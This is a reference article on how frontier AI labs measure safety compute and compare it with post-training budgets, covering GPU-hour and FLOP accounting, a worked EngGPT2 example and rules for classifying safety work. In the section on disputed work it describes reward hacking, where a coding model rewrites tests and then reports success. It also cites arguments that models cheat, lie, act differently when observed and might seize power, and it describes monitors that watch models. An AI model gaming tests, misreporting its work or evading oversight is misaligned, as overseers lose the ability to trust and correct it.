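# Safety compute at frontier AI labs: how it is measured and how it compares with post-training budgets

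## What compute is and where a frontier lab spends it

Safety compute is the computing that an AI company counts as safety work under a stated rule. The term matters mostly for frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs run very large numbers of specialised chips, and projects to make a model safer need time on the same chips as projects to make it more capable. How a lab divides that time gives some indication of its priorities.

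Some labs have published figures on how they divide their compute. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to one safety programme. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* named the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow, and gave a snapshot from inside the company. A safety share could then be compared with the compute a lab uses for post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. The first difficulty in making that comparison is defining "compute".

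### Compute as work and as capacity

"Compute" can mean the arithmetic that chips carry out to train a model or answer a question. It can also mean capacity, the chips a company has available whether or not they are in use. People often confuse the two, which matters for safety claims because a lab could reserve a large block of capacity for its safety teams while those teams use little of it.

*AI and compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, measured the amount of computation used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre. OpenAI thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. The measure is sensible for tracking capability but less helpful for tracking a lab's spending on safety, which is spread over many small jobs as well as a few large ones.

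Three units come up again and again. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. A GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, however much arithmetic it gets through in that time. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip from which today's AI chips descend.)

Chips differ greatly in speed, so adding up hours across different models gives a misleading total. The usual solution is to convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips it counts as. The research group Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

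Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum possible arithmetic that goes to useful work for the model. It falls short of 1 because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish, and it varies with the job. A chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, and typically does far less arithmetic than a chip in a large training run. Two projects can therefore use the same number of GPU-hours but very different amounts of FLOP, so safety's share of compute may differ depending on which unit is used.

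Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges are wide (1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind). The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies, so a list of the chips they own would leave out most of their compute.

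### A model's life

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers. In pre-training, software feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code from the internet and other sources, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is an unreliable assistant.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The lab usually starts by fine-tuning the model on examples of questions with good answers or tasks with good solutions, which adjusts the model's weights as in pretraining but uses far less data. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. An automatic check or another model scores each rollout, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A rollout may be a short answer or a long sequence of actions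 in which the model writes a program, runs it and repairs it. The chips have to generate the whole rollout before the model can learn from it, and this generation can take a large part of the compute.

Rollouts are awkward to classify because generating one is inference, which means running a model without changing it, but its purpose is training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log all their compute in GPU-hours and publish the breakdown. They classify rollouts as "internal inference", together with evaluations and the lab's own coding agents. This is defensible, but anyone who estimated the compute used for reinforcement learning by adding up only the rows marked R&D would leave the rollouts out.

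Post-training used to take little compute compared with pre-training. It is hard to tell from outside how much this has changed, but one useful clue is a series of scores OpenAI released for how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. The commentator thezvi concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception, and that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI concedes that it had little text to test on that the models hadn't already seen. Even if thezvi is right about where the gains came from, that doesn't establish how much compute post-training used.

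The lab also evaluates the model during training and before release by running tests and recording the results. Then it serves the model to customers, and every answer uses some compute. OpenAI's products have around one billion users. Labs can train later models on a little of this traffic, and Dean and Larsen give that part its own box.

This account leaves out the experiments that never become a product. Researchers try a new data mixture or a new way of scoring rollouts on a small model, and usually drop the idea. Epoch AI estimated in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it finds the same pattern at other labs. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers, who now have coding agents available all day, are running more experiments than before. Even an exact compute figure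 for a released model's post-training run would therefore be only a lower bound on the compute the lab used to develop its post-training.

### Research and serving customers

At the broadest level, a lab divides its compute between developing models and serving them. This reference calls the first part research compute, though labs tend to call it R&D compute. It includes training, experiments and evaluation. From reported figures, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, with a larger share going to research in 2024.

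Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute spending to research. Its IPO prospectus puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes as the company's biggest expense. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, or at most 27 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* allows up to $640 million for free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same calculation for a year earlier gives a share of about half.

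These are shares of money, and shares of chip time could differ because Anthropic uses four families of chips at different prices and pays more per unit for capacity it buys at short notice. It treats compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and it is debatable whether those chips belong in the lab's total compute. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it includes the capacity Anthropic pays for and excludes Microsoft's, which OpenAI did not pay for. The choice can change a lab's estimated compute by around 10 to 25 percent, which also changes every share of the total. It is similarly unclear whether to count idle chips, such as spares, machines under repair and racks not yet in use, which are part of capacity but do no work. In a sample disclosure with figures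 invented for illustration, Dean and Larsen assign 7 percent to idle chips and 4 percent to research with little effect on capabilities. At that scale, including idle chips in the total changes a small safety share only slightly, while including customer traffic changes it a lot.

### Where safety work uses the same chips

Safety work happens at nearly every stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes confining models to sealed-off test environments during research, testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal use, and guarding against misuse in public release. Some of this work needs few AI chips. Sealing off a test environment, for example, mainly takes software and permissions. Of the work that does need chips, some is training and some is not.

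Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is training. The lab fine-tunes it on examples of good refusals, or runs reinforcement learning in which a second model scores each rollout against a written policy on what the trained model should and should not do. Both methods use the same kinds of computation as any other post-training, so people have to decide which runs to label as safety work.

To test for dangerous capabilities, a lab gives the model tasks such as hacking problems or questions about pathogens and measures how far it gets. These tests usually involve no training, so they leave the model unchanged.

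Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, mostly consists of running the model and recording its internal activity. Some methods then train a small helper model to interpret the recordings. This step is training, although customers never use the helper model.

Monitors are the oddest case. A monitor is a system that watches another model at work and raises an alarm or blocks an action. OpenAI's newer one, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* describes it, starts with cheap detectors that scan the model's internal activity token by token, and passes anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. OpenAI requires it during reinforcement learning for its stronger models. So there are chips that do safety work in the middle of a training run and train nothing. (The lab did have to train the monitor at some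 point, and that cost is training.)

Safety compute in the broad sense includes all of this. Safety training compute is only the part used to train models, so it excludes monitoring and evaluation. It is the better quantity to compare with a post-training budget, because both measure training. Published shares tend to use the broad sense. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what Anthropic counted, which combines training with work that is mostly not training.

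### Six percent of what?

If a lab announces that it spends 6 percent of compute on safety, that could mean 3, 4 or 6 percent of its total compute, even if everyone agrees on what counts as safety. If the lab means 6 percent of research compute, safety gets 3 percent of the total when research takes half of all compute, and 4 percent when research takes two-thirds. If the lab means 6 percent of all its compute and research takes two-thirds, safety gets 9 percent of research compute.

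The safety share also depends on the period measured. It falls in a week when the lab is running a huge pre-training job, because total compute rises, though the safety teams may be as busy as before. It could jump in a week of tests before a release.

The safety share also depends on what a lab counts as safety. Suppose 6 of every 100 units of compute go to work that everyone would call safety, and another 10 go to training that makes the model both more obedient and more useful. The share is 6 percent if the lab leaves out the second kind, 16 percent if it counts all of it, and 11 percent if it counts half.

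Anthropic's own figure for safety was about 6 percent of its research compute in one sample week of July 2026, excluding work that advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the same release, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, said that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". Within about a day, press coverage had broadened the total from research compute to computing resources and narrowed the safety category to monitoring.

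A small share of compute doesn't prove that a lab puts little effort into safety. Some safety research needs skilled people more than it needs chips, a caveat Anthropic attached to its number, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A reader who meets a figure of this kind can ask the following, in the order that the rest of this reference takes:

1. In what unit did the lab count, and did it count work done or capacity held?
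2. Which activities does it call safety?
3. What did it do with training runs that serve safety and other aims at once?
4. Does the figure include monitors, classifiers and evaluations?
5. Is it a promise or a measurement, of which total, and over what period?
6. How large is it beside the lab's post-training budget, with both counted the same way?
7. Who outside the lab could check it, and with what evidence?

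## Measuring the compute of a post-training run

Comparing a lab's safety work with its post-training first requires a figure for the post-training. The engineers who run the chips can produce one in five steps. They define what counts as part of the run, log the hours used on each type of chip, convert those hours to one unit, estimate the FLOP, and record what the figure leaves out. The math is easy, and most of the room for disagreement is in where the run begins and what was left out.

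### From the boundary to a total in hours

The engineers define what to measure by choosing a starting checkpoint, a final checkpoint and a rule for which attempts count. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The starting checkpoint is usually the model at the end of pre-training, and the final one is usually the model the lab releases. Some developers add mid-training between pre-training and post-training. In this stage, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on smaller and better datasets, often full of worked solutions. People might classify it as either pre-training or post-training. The rule for attempts determines whether the total includes only the runs that led to the released model, or also runs that crashed or that researchers abandoned.

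The next step is to log each job, which should include recording the type of chip, the number of chips, and the start and finish times. A job that holds 64 chips for 10 hours counts as 640 GPU-hours, including any time it spent waiting for a broken disk, because nobody else could use the chips in the meantime. A reinforcement learning job may divide its chips into groups, with one group generating rollouts, another updating the model, and perhaps a third running the model that scores the rollouts. Each group should have its own line in the log, since the groups may use different types of chip and will use them differently.

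To add up hours on different chips, the engineers multiply each type's hours by the number of H100s one chip counts as. Epoch AI counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as about 0.66. In a made-up example, a run spends 1,000 GB200-hours updating a model and 3,000 Trainium2-hours generating its rollouts. Generation takes 75 percent of the raw hours. After conversion, updating takes 2,530 H100-equivalent hours and generation takes about 1,970, or 44 percent of the total.

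Mixing precisions is an easy mistake to make in this conversion. A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about half that at 16 bits. The older A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion. Dividing 312 by 1,979 values an A100 at 16 percent of an H100, but comparing both chips at 16 bits gives about 32 percent.

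H100-equivalents are based on peak arithmetic speed, but memory speed often limits generation. They therefore understate how useful a chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed is for rollouts. For a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, it would help if the lab published the raw hours by chip type alongside the converted total.

### Two ways to estimate FLOP

To estimate the FLOP, one can start from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. For training, the usual approximation is

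training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, with repeats counted each time (five passes over a billion tokens make 5 billion). The 6 comes from two parts of the work. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes 4 more.

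A model that only generates text skips the backward part, so

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens it reads and writes. Both approximations ignore most of the cost of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. That cost is minor for short texts but grows with length, so the formulas will come out too low for rollouts that run to tens of thousands of tokens.

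Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the model is divided into sub-networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts add no compute for that token, so N should be the number of active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total.

The other method starts from the chips:

FLOP ≈ H × 3,600 × P × U

Here H is the number of GPU-hours, 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second at the precision used in the run, and U is utilization, written as a fraction. An engineer inside the lab can look up H and P. U is harder to find. People usually calculate how much arithmetic each token needs from the model's design, multiply that by the tokens processed per second, and divide by the peak speed. This calculation already contains a version of the first estimate, so agreement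 between the two methods is less reassuring than it seems. Outsiders who have only the GPU-hours must guess U. If they guess 20 percent and the true figure is 8 percent, their FLOP estimate will be 2.5 times the true value.

### Reinforcement learning needs both formulas

Fine-tuning on existing text needs only the training formula, but reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate rollouts. If a model with N parameters generates T tokens of rollouts and then trains once on all of them, generation takes 2NT FLOP and training takes 6NT, for a total of 8NT. Using only the training formula would leave out a quarter of that total.

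Generation's share of the arithmetic depends on the training method. When all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, comparing them provides little training signal in many methods, so a lab may discard them all. If the model trains on a fraction f of what it generated, the total is (2 + 6f) × N × T. At f = 0.5, generation makes up 40 percent of that total. Training several times on the same rollouts lowers generation's share. If a second model with M active parameters reads and scores every rollout, it adds about 2 × M × T to the total.

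Generation usually takes a much larger share of a run's GPU-hours than of its FLOP. For example, a model with 10 billion active parameters might make a million attempts of 5,000 tokens each, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Generating the attempts takes 10²⁰ FLOP and training on them takes 3 × 10²⁰. If utilization is 5 percent in generation and 40 percent in training (again, invented figures), generation takes about 556 GPU-hours and training about 208. Generation is then a quarter of the FLOP but nearly three-quarters of the GPU-hours. Utilization for the whole run is about 15 percent, well above the rate in generation and well below the rate in training.

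Training models to act as agents widens the gap between the chip-hours logged and the arithmetic done. When a rollout involves writing and running a program, the AI chips may sit idle while an ordinary processor runs it, but the log still includes that time.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute used by a small-scale loop of this kind. The method is meant to teach models that refuse harmful requests in English to refuse them in other languages too, such as Bengali. The model answers a harmful question in the target language, and a frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the question in English, supplies a target for each token of the answer. The model has to generate answers before it trains, but this is not reinforcement learning because nothing scores each answer as a whole.

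On a single GPU, one pass through the data took 2.10 hours for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 1.05 hours for plain fine-tuning on ready-made answers. For a Qwen 3 model of the same size, the times were 2.98 and 1.12 hours. The Qwen model's answers averaged 458 tokens and the Llama model's averaged 136, which probably explains much of the difference between the models. Running the frozen copy took only 14 minutes for Llama and 18 minutes for Qwen. Most of the remaining extra time was presumably spent generating answers.

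### A worked example: EngGPT2

Few developers publish enough detail for a reader to follow the whole calculation. Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, did so in March 2026 for a fairly small model. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Each layer uses 8 of its 64 experts at a time. The team trained the model on A100 chips and reported the hours, utilization and FLOP for each stage, partly to show that its training compute is far below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law adds further duties.

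| Stage | GPU-hours (A100) | Average utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Sum of the stages | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |
| Total as stated | about 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

For the pre-training row, the formula multiplies 235,000 GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, by 312 trillion operations per second and by 0.21, which gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. The team used 256 chips for about the first 8 days of a 23-day run and 512 after that, which comes to about 233,000 GPU-hours, close to the 235,000 used above.

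The stages add up to 253,000 GPU-hours, and the stated total is about 250,000, a difference that rounding can explain. The FLOP figures add up to their stated total. The figure of 2,000 GPU-hours for long-context training, which teaches the model to handle long documents, looks odd. That stage took about 20 hours on up to 512 chips, and would have used 10,240 GPU-hours if all of them had run throughout. Even then, post-training's share of the hours would fall only from 1.6 to 1.5 percent.

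Post-training took about 4,000 of the 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 percent, but used only 3.6 × 10²⁰ of the 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6 percent. The shares differ because the chips did less arithmetic per hour in post-training than in pre-training. At full speed, 4,000 hours on A100s would yield about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so utilization in post-training was about 8 percent. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low utilization to small batches, frequent pauses for the chips to synchronise, evaluation steps, and text generation one token at a time. An outsider who assumed that post-training had the same 21 percent utilization as pre-training would have estimated 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than two and a half times the actual figure.

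Share of GPU-hours is a better measure than FLOP for comparing safety work with post-training, because a chip running at 8 percent of its peak is as unavailable to other users as one running at 40 percent. FLOP are more useful for judging how large a training run was.

The share of EngGPT2's compute that went to post-training depends more on which stages count as post-training than on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. The model's mid-training stage used public reasoning datasets, some of them built for post-training, formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. Counting this stage as post-training raises the share from 1.6 to 6.3 percent of GPU-hours and from 0.6 to 2.6 percent of FLOP.

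As a second check, the token formula gives a pre-training estimate of 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 2.5 × 10¹², or 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, for 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. This is about a fifth below the chip-based estimate, which is reasonable because 3 billion is a rounded number and the formula omits attention. Using all 16 billion parameters instead would give 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the chips could have reached only at 91 percent utilization.

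The same check works less well for post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on examples, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning. Ciarfaglia and colleagues give the fine-tuning data as about 2.5 billion tokens and say the model went through it five times. But the datasets they list total 456 million tokens, and five passes over those would be 2.3 billion, so the 2.5 billion figure may already include the repeats. The answer pairs add about a billion tokens. Depending on whether the repeats are already included, the formula gives between 0.6 and 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with the reported 3.6 × 10²⁰. The rest could be attention over long examples, evaluation, or trial runs missing from the description, but there is no breakdown to confirm this.

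EngGPT2 is a poor guide to the size of a frontier lab's post-training, where reinforcement learning can take far more compute.

### What a GPU-hour figure leaves out

The largest omission is usually the compute used before the final runs, on pilots, failed settings, crashed runs, and repeats to check that a result wasn't luck.

A small safety project illustrates how much compute a count of the main experiment alone can miss. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared ways of training a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They paid $88.60 for 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer graphics cards. The main experiment took 45.1 of those hours, or 41 percent, so the total was 2.4 times the main experiment's hours. The rest went to pilots, follow-up experiments, setup, downloads, and generating the written reasons used to train some of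 the classifiers.

Even this careful account is slightly inconsistent about what it counts. The 45.1 hours include 2.2 hours of testing models the team had not trained, and the 109 hours exclude 8.65 hours of early pilots on a laptop. Most of the training runs were very short. In the simplest version of the task, a run took about 15 minutes, and the team repeated each one with 15 random seeds to see how much the results varied. If the team had aimed to release one classifier, it could have reported 15 minutes for "the training run", even though the project used 109 hours.

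Compute figures also often leave out the generation of synthetic data. Developers often have a stronger model write the examples on which a weaker one will train, and this may have happened months earlier, on other chips, under another team's budget. For EngGPT2, larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The team made the billion tokens of answer pairs with two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. If the larger model had processed all of those tokens, the generation formula would give 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 18 percent of the whole post-training figure. The true figure is lower because the small model wrote part of the text. The team doesn't report generation compute separately, so a reader can't tell whether the 4,000 hours include it.

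Qin and colleagues state that their GPU-hours include the rollouts and the frozen copy's work, and they report the cost of preparing answers beforehand separately. This separation affects the comparison between methods. Plain fine-tuning appeared to take only about an hour, but its training answers came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the team paid to use. Those answers were generated on someone else's chips, so the team's log doesn't include the compute for them. A frontier lab generates such data on its own chips and may well record the compute as inference instead of training.

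Their table of hours also covers only a single pass with settings already chosen. They chose those settings by searching over two batch sizes and five learning rates, which makes ten combinations for each method if they tried them all.

The compute used by models that grade other models is also easy to overlook. A reward model scores rollouts during reinforcement learning, and a judge model grades the finished model's test answers. Either may run as a shared service with its own log. In one of their tests, Qin and colleagues collected 280,000 responses from the models and methods they compared, and three separate judge models judged nearly all of them. The hours per training pass do not include any of this judging.

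Ordinary evaluation also adds compute. At the end of EngGPT2's post-training, the team averaged the parameters of different checkpoints to combine their strengths. They tried many mixtures of 16 saved checkpoints and tested each one. Averaging takes almost no time on an AI chip, but running a set of benchmarks on every mixture takes longer.

The two safety papers describe small research projects from universities, a Chinese research laboratory and the company Fiddler AI. They show how the accounting works but are not evidence of the scale of a frontier lab's safety training. The factor of 2.4 also does not apply to a lab that runs thousands of experiments for each model it releases.

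The last of the five steps, stating what was left out, takes only a few lines. Here is a possible version for EngGPT2. Post-training, from the end of mid-training to the released model, took about 4,000 A100-hours (roughly 1,300 H100-equivalent hours at 16-bit speeds) and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This total covers fine-tuning and training on answer pairs. The developers have not said how much of it was used for evaluation and discarded runs, or whether it includes running the larger models that wrote the data.

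## Deciding which work counts as safety

A complete log of GPU-hours shows which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long, but someone still has to decide which of those jobs were safety work. Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research (work that makes models more powerful).

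### The kinds of work in dispute

Training a model to refuse help with a biological weapon is clearly safety work. But refusal training can go too far, and the lab then has to train the model to stop refusing harmless questions. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which could score well on a refusal test and still fail someone in a crisis (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Training that corrects this is also safety work, whereas training a model to stop refusing questions about chemistry homework mostly makes it more convenient to use.

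Training against deception and reward hacking is harder to classify. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, as when a coding model that can't repair a program rewrites the test so that the program passes, then reports success. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and he thinks this could eventually lead to AI systems seizing power. If he is right, work to stop it is central to safety. But customers also dislike agents that fake their results, and reinforcement learning works badly when a model can collect the reward without learning the task, so a lab with no interest in safety would still fund some of this work. The case for counting the work as safety is strongest when it targets behaviour that customers would rarely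 notice, such as a model acting differently when it appears to be under observation.

Christiano adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A project intended to improve safety can therefore make the model more dangerous. A safety share based on aims measures effort, whether or not the work succeeds.

Interpretability counts as safety work when researchers use it to look for harmful or hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons, the small units inside a model, are useful for this. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. The case against counting interpretability as safety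 is that engineers who understand a model's internals can also fix its mistakes or train it more efficiently. Shone and Dunlap could steer a model's behaviour through its neurons about as well as with trained methods, and a product team might use the same technique to adjust a chatbot's tone.

In practice this seldom matters much for a compute total, because the neuron methods need no extra training and use few chips.

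Tests for dangerous capabilities seem to belong under safety, even though they don't make the model itself safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates "safety progress", the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from "risk evaluation", the ability to track how much risk a development carries. These tests are risk evaluation, and a lab that doesn't know its model can write working cyberattacks won't know that it needs safeguards against them. A better argument for excluding them is that a hacking test also shows researchers how well the model programs, and they can turn the same tasks into training material. A sensible criterion is whether the result can change a decision about safeguards or release. If the lab runs the test mainly to track its progress or to advertise the model, it is capability work.

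Robustness to misuse means that a model's safeguards hold up when people try to get around them. Most work on this is safety work, but some of it also protects the business. One example is defending against adversarial distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's outputs without permission and trains a second model on them, which may have similar abilities and no safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences that include model training, classifiers and adversarial testing. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered the model's hidden reasoning 54.0 percent of the time on GPT-6 Astra with the original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. OpenAI presents this mainly as a safety matter because a copied model might help with cyberattacks that the original would refuse. It also acknowledges an intellectual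 property concern, and a company would want to stop competitors from copying its product even if the copies were harmless.

Securing a model's weights (its parameters) can also be counted either as safety work or as ordinary business security. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring and train away its refusals. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and suggests a law requiring the companies to fix this before training more powerful models. But the weights are among the most valuable things a lab owns, so it would guard them even without safety concerns. The classification affects a budget in dollars more than one in compute, because weight security depends mostly on staff, access controls and ordinary computers.

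### Training from human feedback

How a lab classifies its training from human feedback may affect its safety share more than any of these choices. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The lab trains a reward model to predict which answer they will pick, then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

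The method began partly as alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A good answer is hard to define with a formula, but people can often recognise one. Christiano, who now leads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method while working at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021. Wiblin, who introduces Christiano's lectures, calls it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible". It therefore has a good claim to be both a contribution to alignment and the basis of a very successful product.

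The best argument for counting training on preference comparisons as safety work is that it teaches a model to follow people's wishes. A model that ignored its users' intentions would be unsafe even if it had learned which topics were forbidden. Labs can also use the same comparisons to teach honesty, caution and refusal.

However, much of what people reward in an answer has little to do with safety. They like answers that are correct, clear and the right length. A lab that cared only about sales would collect these preferences too. People can also prefer a flattering or confident answer to a true one, which may teach the model to please its raters at the expense of honesty.

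The form of training is weak evidence of its purpose. EngGPT2 was trained on pairs of model-written answers, with the same kind of comparison but no human feedback. The purpose was presumably to make it answer more like the larger of the two models that wrote the pairs. If a lab counted all training on preferences as safety, work like this would raise its safety share even if none of the questions concerned harm.

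It therefore seems best to treat general human-feedback training as mixed and, where the lab has records of what the raters were judging, to classify it on that basis. Comparisons that reward honesty about mistakes count as safety data, while those that reward a better meeting summary count as product data. When one training run uses both, the lab also has to divide the run's compute between safety and product work.

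### Rules for whole projects

A lab needs a rule for projects with several aims. It could count everything its safety team runs, which is easy because the log already has the information needed. Under the scheme Dean and Larsen propose, for example, the entry for each research job includes its owner. But a lab can then raise its safety share by moving people around. If the group that does human-feedback training starts reporting to the head of safety, the share jumps even though the lab is running the same jobs. The rule also undercounts safety work at labs that spread it among their product teams. It leaves out, for instance, refusal training done by the main post-training team.

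Classifying each project by its main purpose avoids this problem but requires judgement. The lab counts all of a project's compute if safety is the main aim and none of it otherwise, so a close call between safety and capability on a 10-unit project changes the safety total by 10 units. The researchers describing the projects may know which answer their managers would prefer. This rule can also miss a lot of safety work inside a large project with a commercial aim.

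An exclusive-purpose rule counts only work that has no aim other than safety. It is harder to inflate, though a lab could still describe a useful capability gain as an accident. Its main fault is undercounting, since it would exclude most training against reward hacking and most human-feedback training. It also gives labs an incentive to choose narrower methods, because a lab would report less safety compute if it adopted a method that made models both more honest and better at science than if it chose one that improved honesty alone.

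With a proportional split, the lab assigns part of each mixed project to safety, so somebody has to choose the fractions. Counting 5 percent of a 60-unit pre-training run as safety adds 3 units, which may be more than the safety team uses in total. The method can also undercount. Suppose a lab would have run a 10-unit project for its safety benefit alone, and would also have run it for its commercial benefit alone. Assigning 5 units to each aim understates how much compute the lab was willing to use for either.

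The last rule counts only the compute that a lab would not have used anyway. If the lab would have used 4 units on an honesty project for its customers' sake but used 6 because of safety, the rule counts 2. Of the five rules, this one comes closest to measuring how much compute a lab gives up for safety, and it addresses the objection that human-feedback training would happen regardless. However, nobody can observe what the lab would have done otherwise. A lab could claim that it would have skipped nearly all its safety work, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. The rule also undercounts safety work that customers or the law demand, because the lab would do it anyway. If a new law required every lab to test for dangerous capabilities, the tests could disappear from the total even as labs ran more of them.

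### One week, several answers

In a hypothetical week, a lab uses 100 units of research compute: 3 on work whose only aim is safety, 6 on work mainly for safety, 10 on work that serves safety and capability equally, and 81 on capability.

Counting only exclusive safety work gives a share of 3 percent. The main-purpose rule gives 9 percent if the lab leaves out the evenly mixed work, as Anthropic did for its 2026 figure. Adding half of the evenly mixed work gives 14 percent, and adding all of it gives 19 percent. The highest share is more than six times the lowest, and the lab can report any of them without misstating its GPU-hours. It would meet a 10 percent target only if it counted half or all of the evenly mixed work.

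The 14 percent figure still includes all 6 mainly-safety units. If a lab split those too and counted two-thirds of them as safety, it would get 12 percent.

The other two rules depend on facts that this breakdown leaves out. If the safety team ran all 3 exclusive units, 4 of the mainly-safety units and 1 of the evenly mixed units, the share by team would be 8 percent. If the lab would have done half of the mainly-safety work and all of the evenly mixed work anyway for commercial reasons, the share that counts as extra spending due to safety would be 6 percent.

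### Dean and Larsen's line

Dean and Larsen define capability work rather than safety work, because they want AI companies to slow down by moving compute out of capabilities R&D. They count all compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AIs, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. Supplement C of their proposal is about where to draw the line between capabilities research and other research.

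Under this definition, the 10 evenly mixed units in the invented week count as capabilities work, as do any of the 6 mainly-safety units that have some capability benefit. That could bring the capabilities total to as many as 97 of the 100 units. General human-feedback training would also count as capabilities work, whatever its inventors intended.

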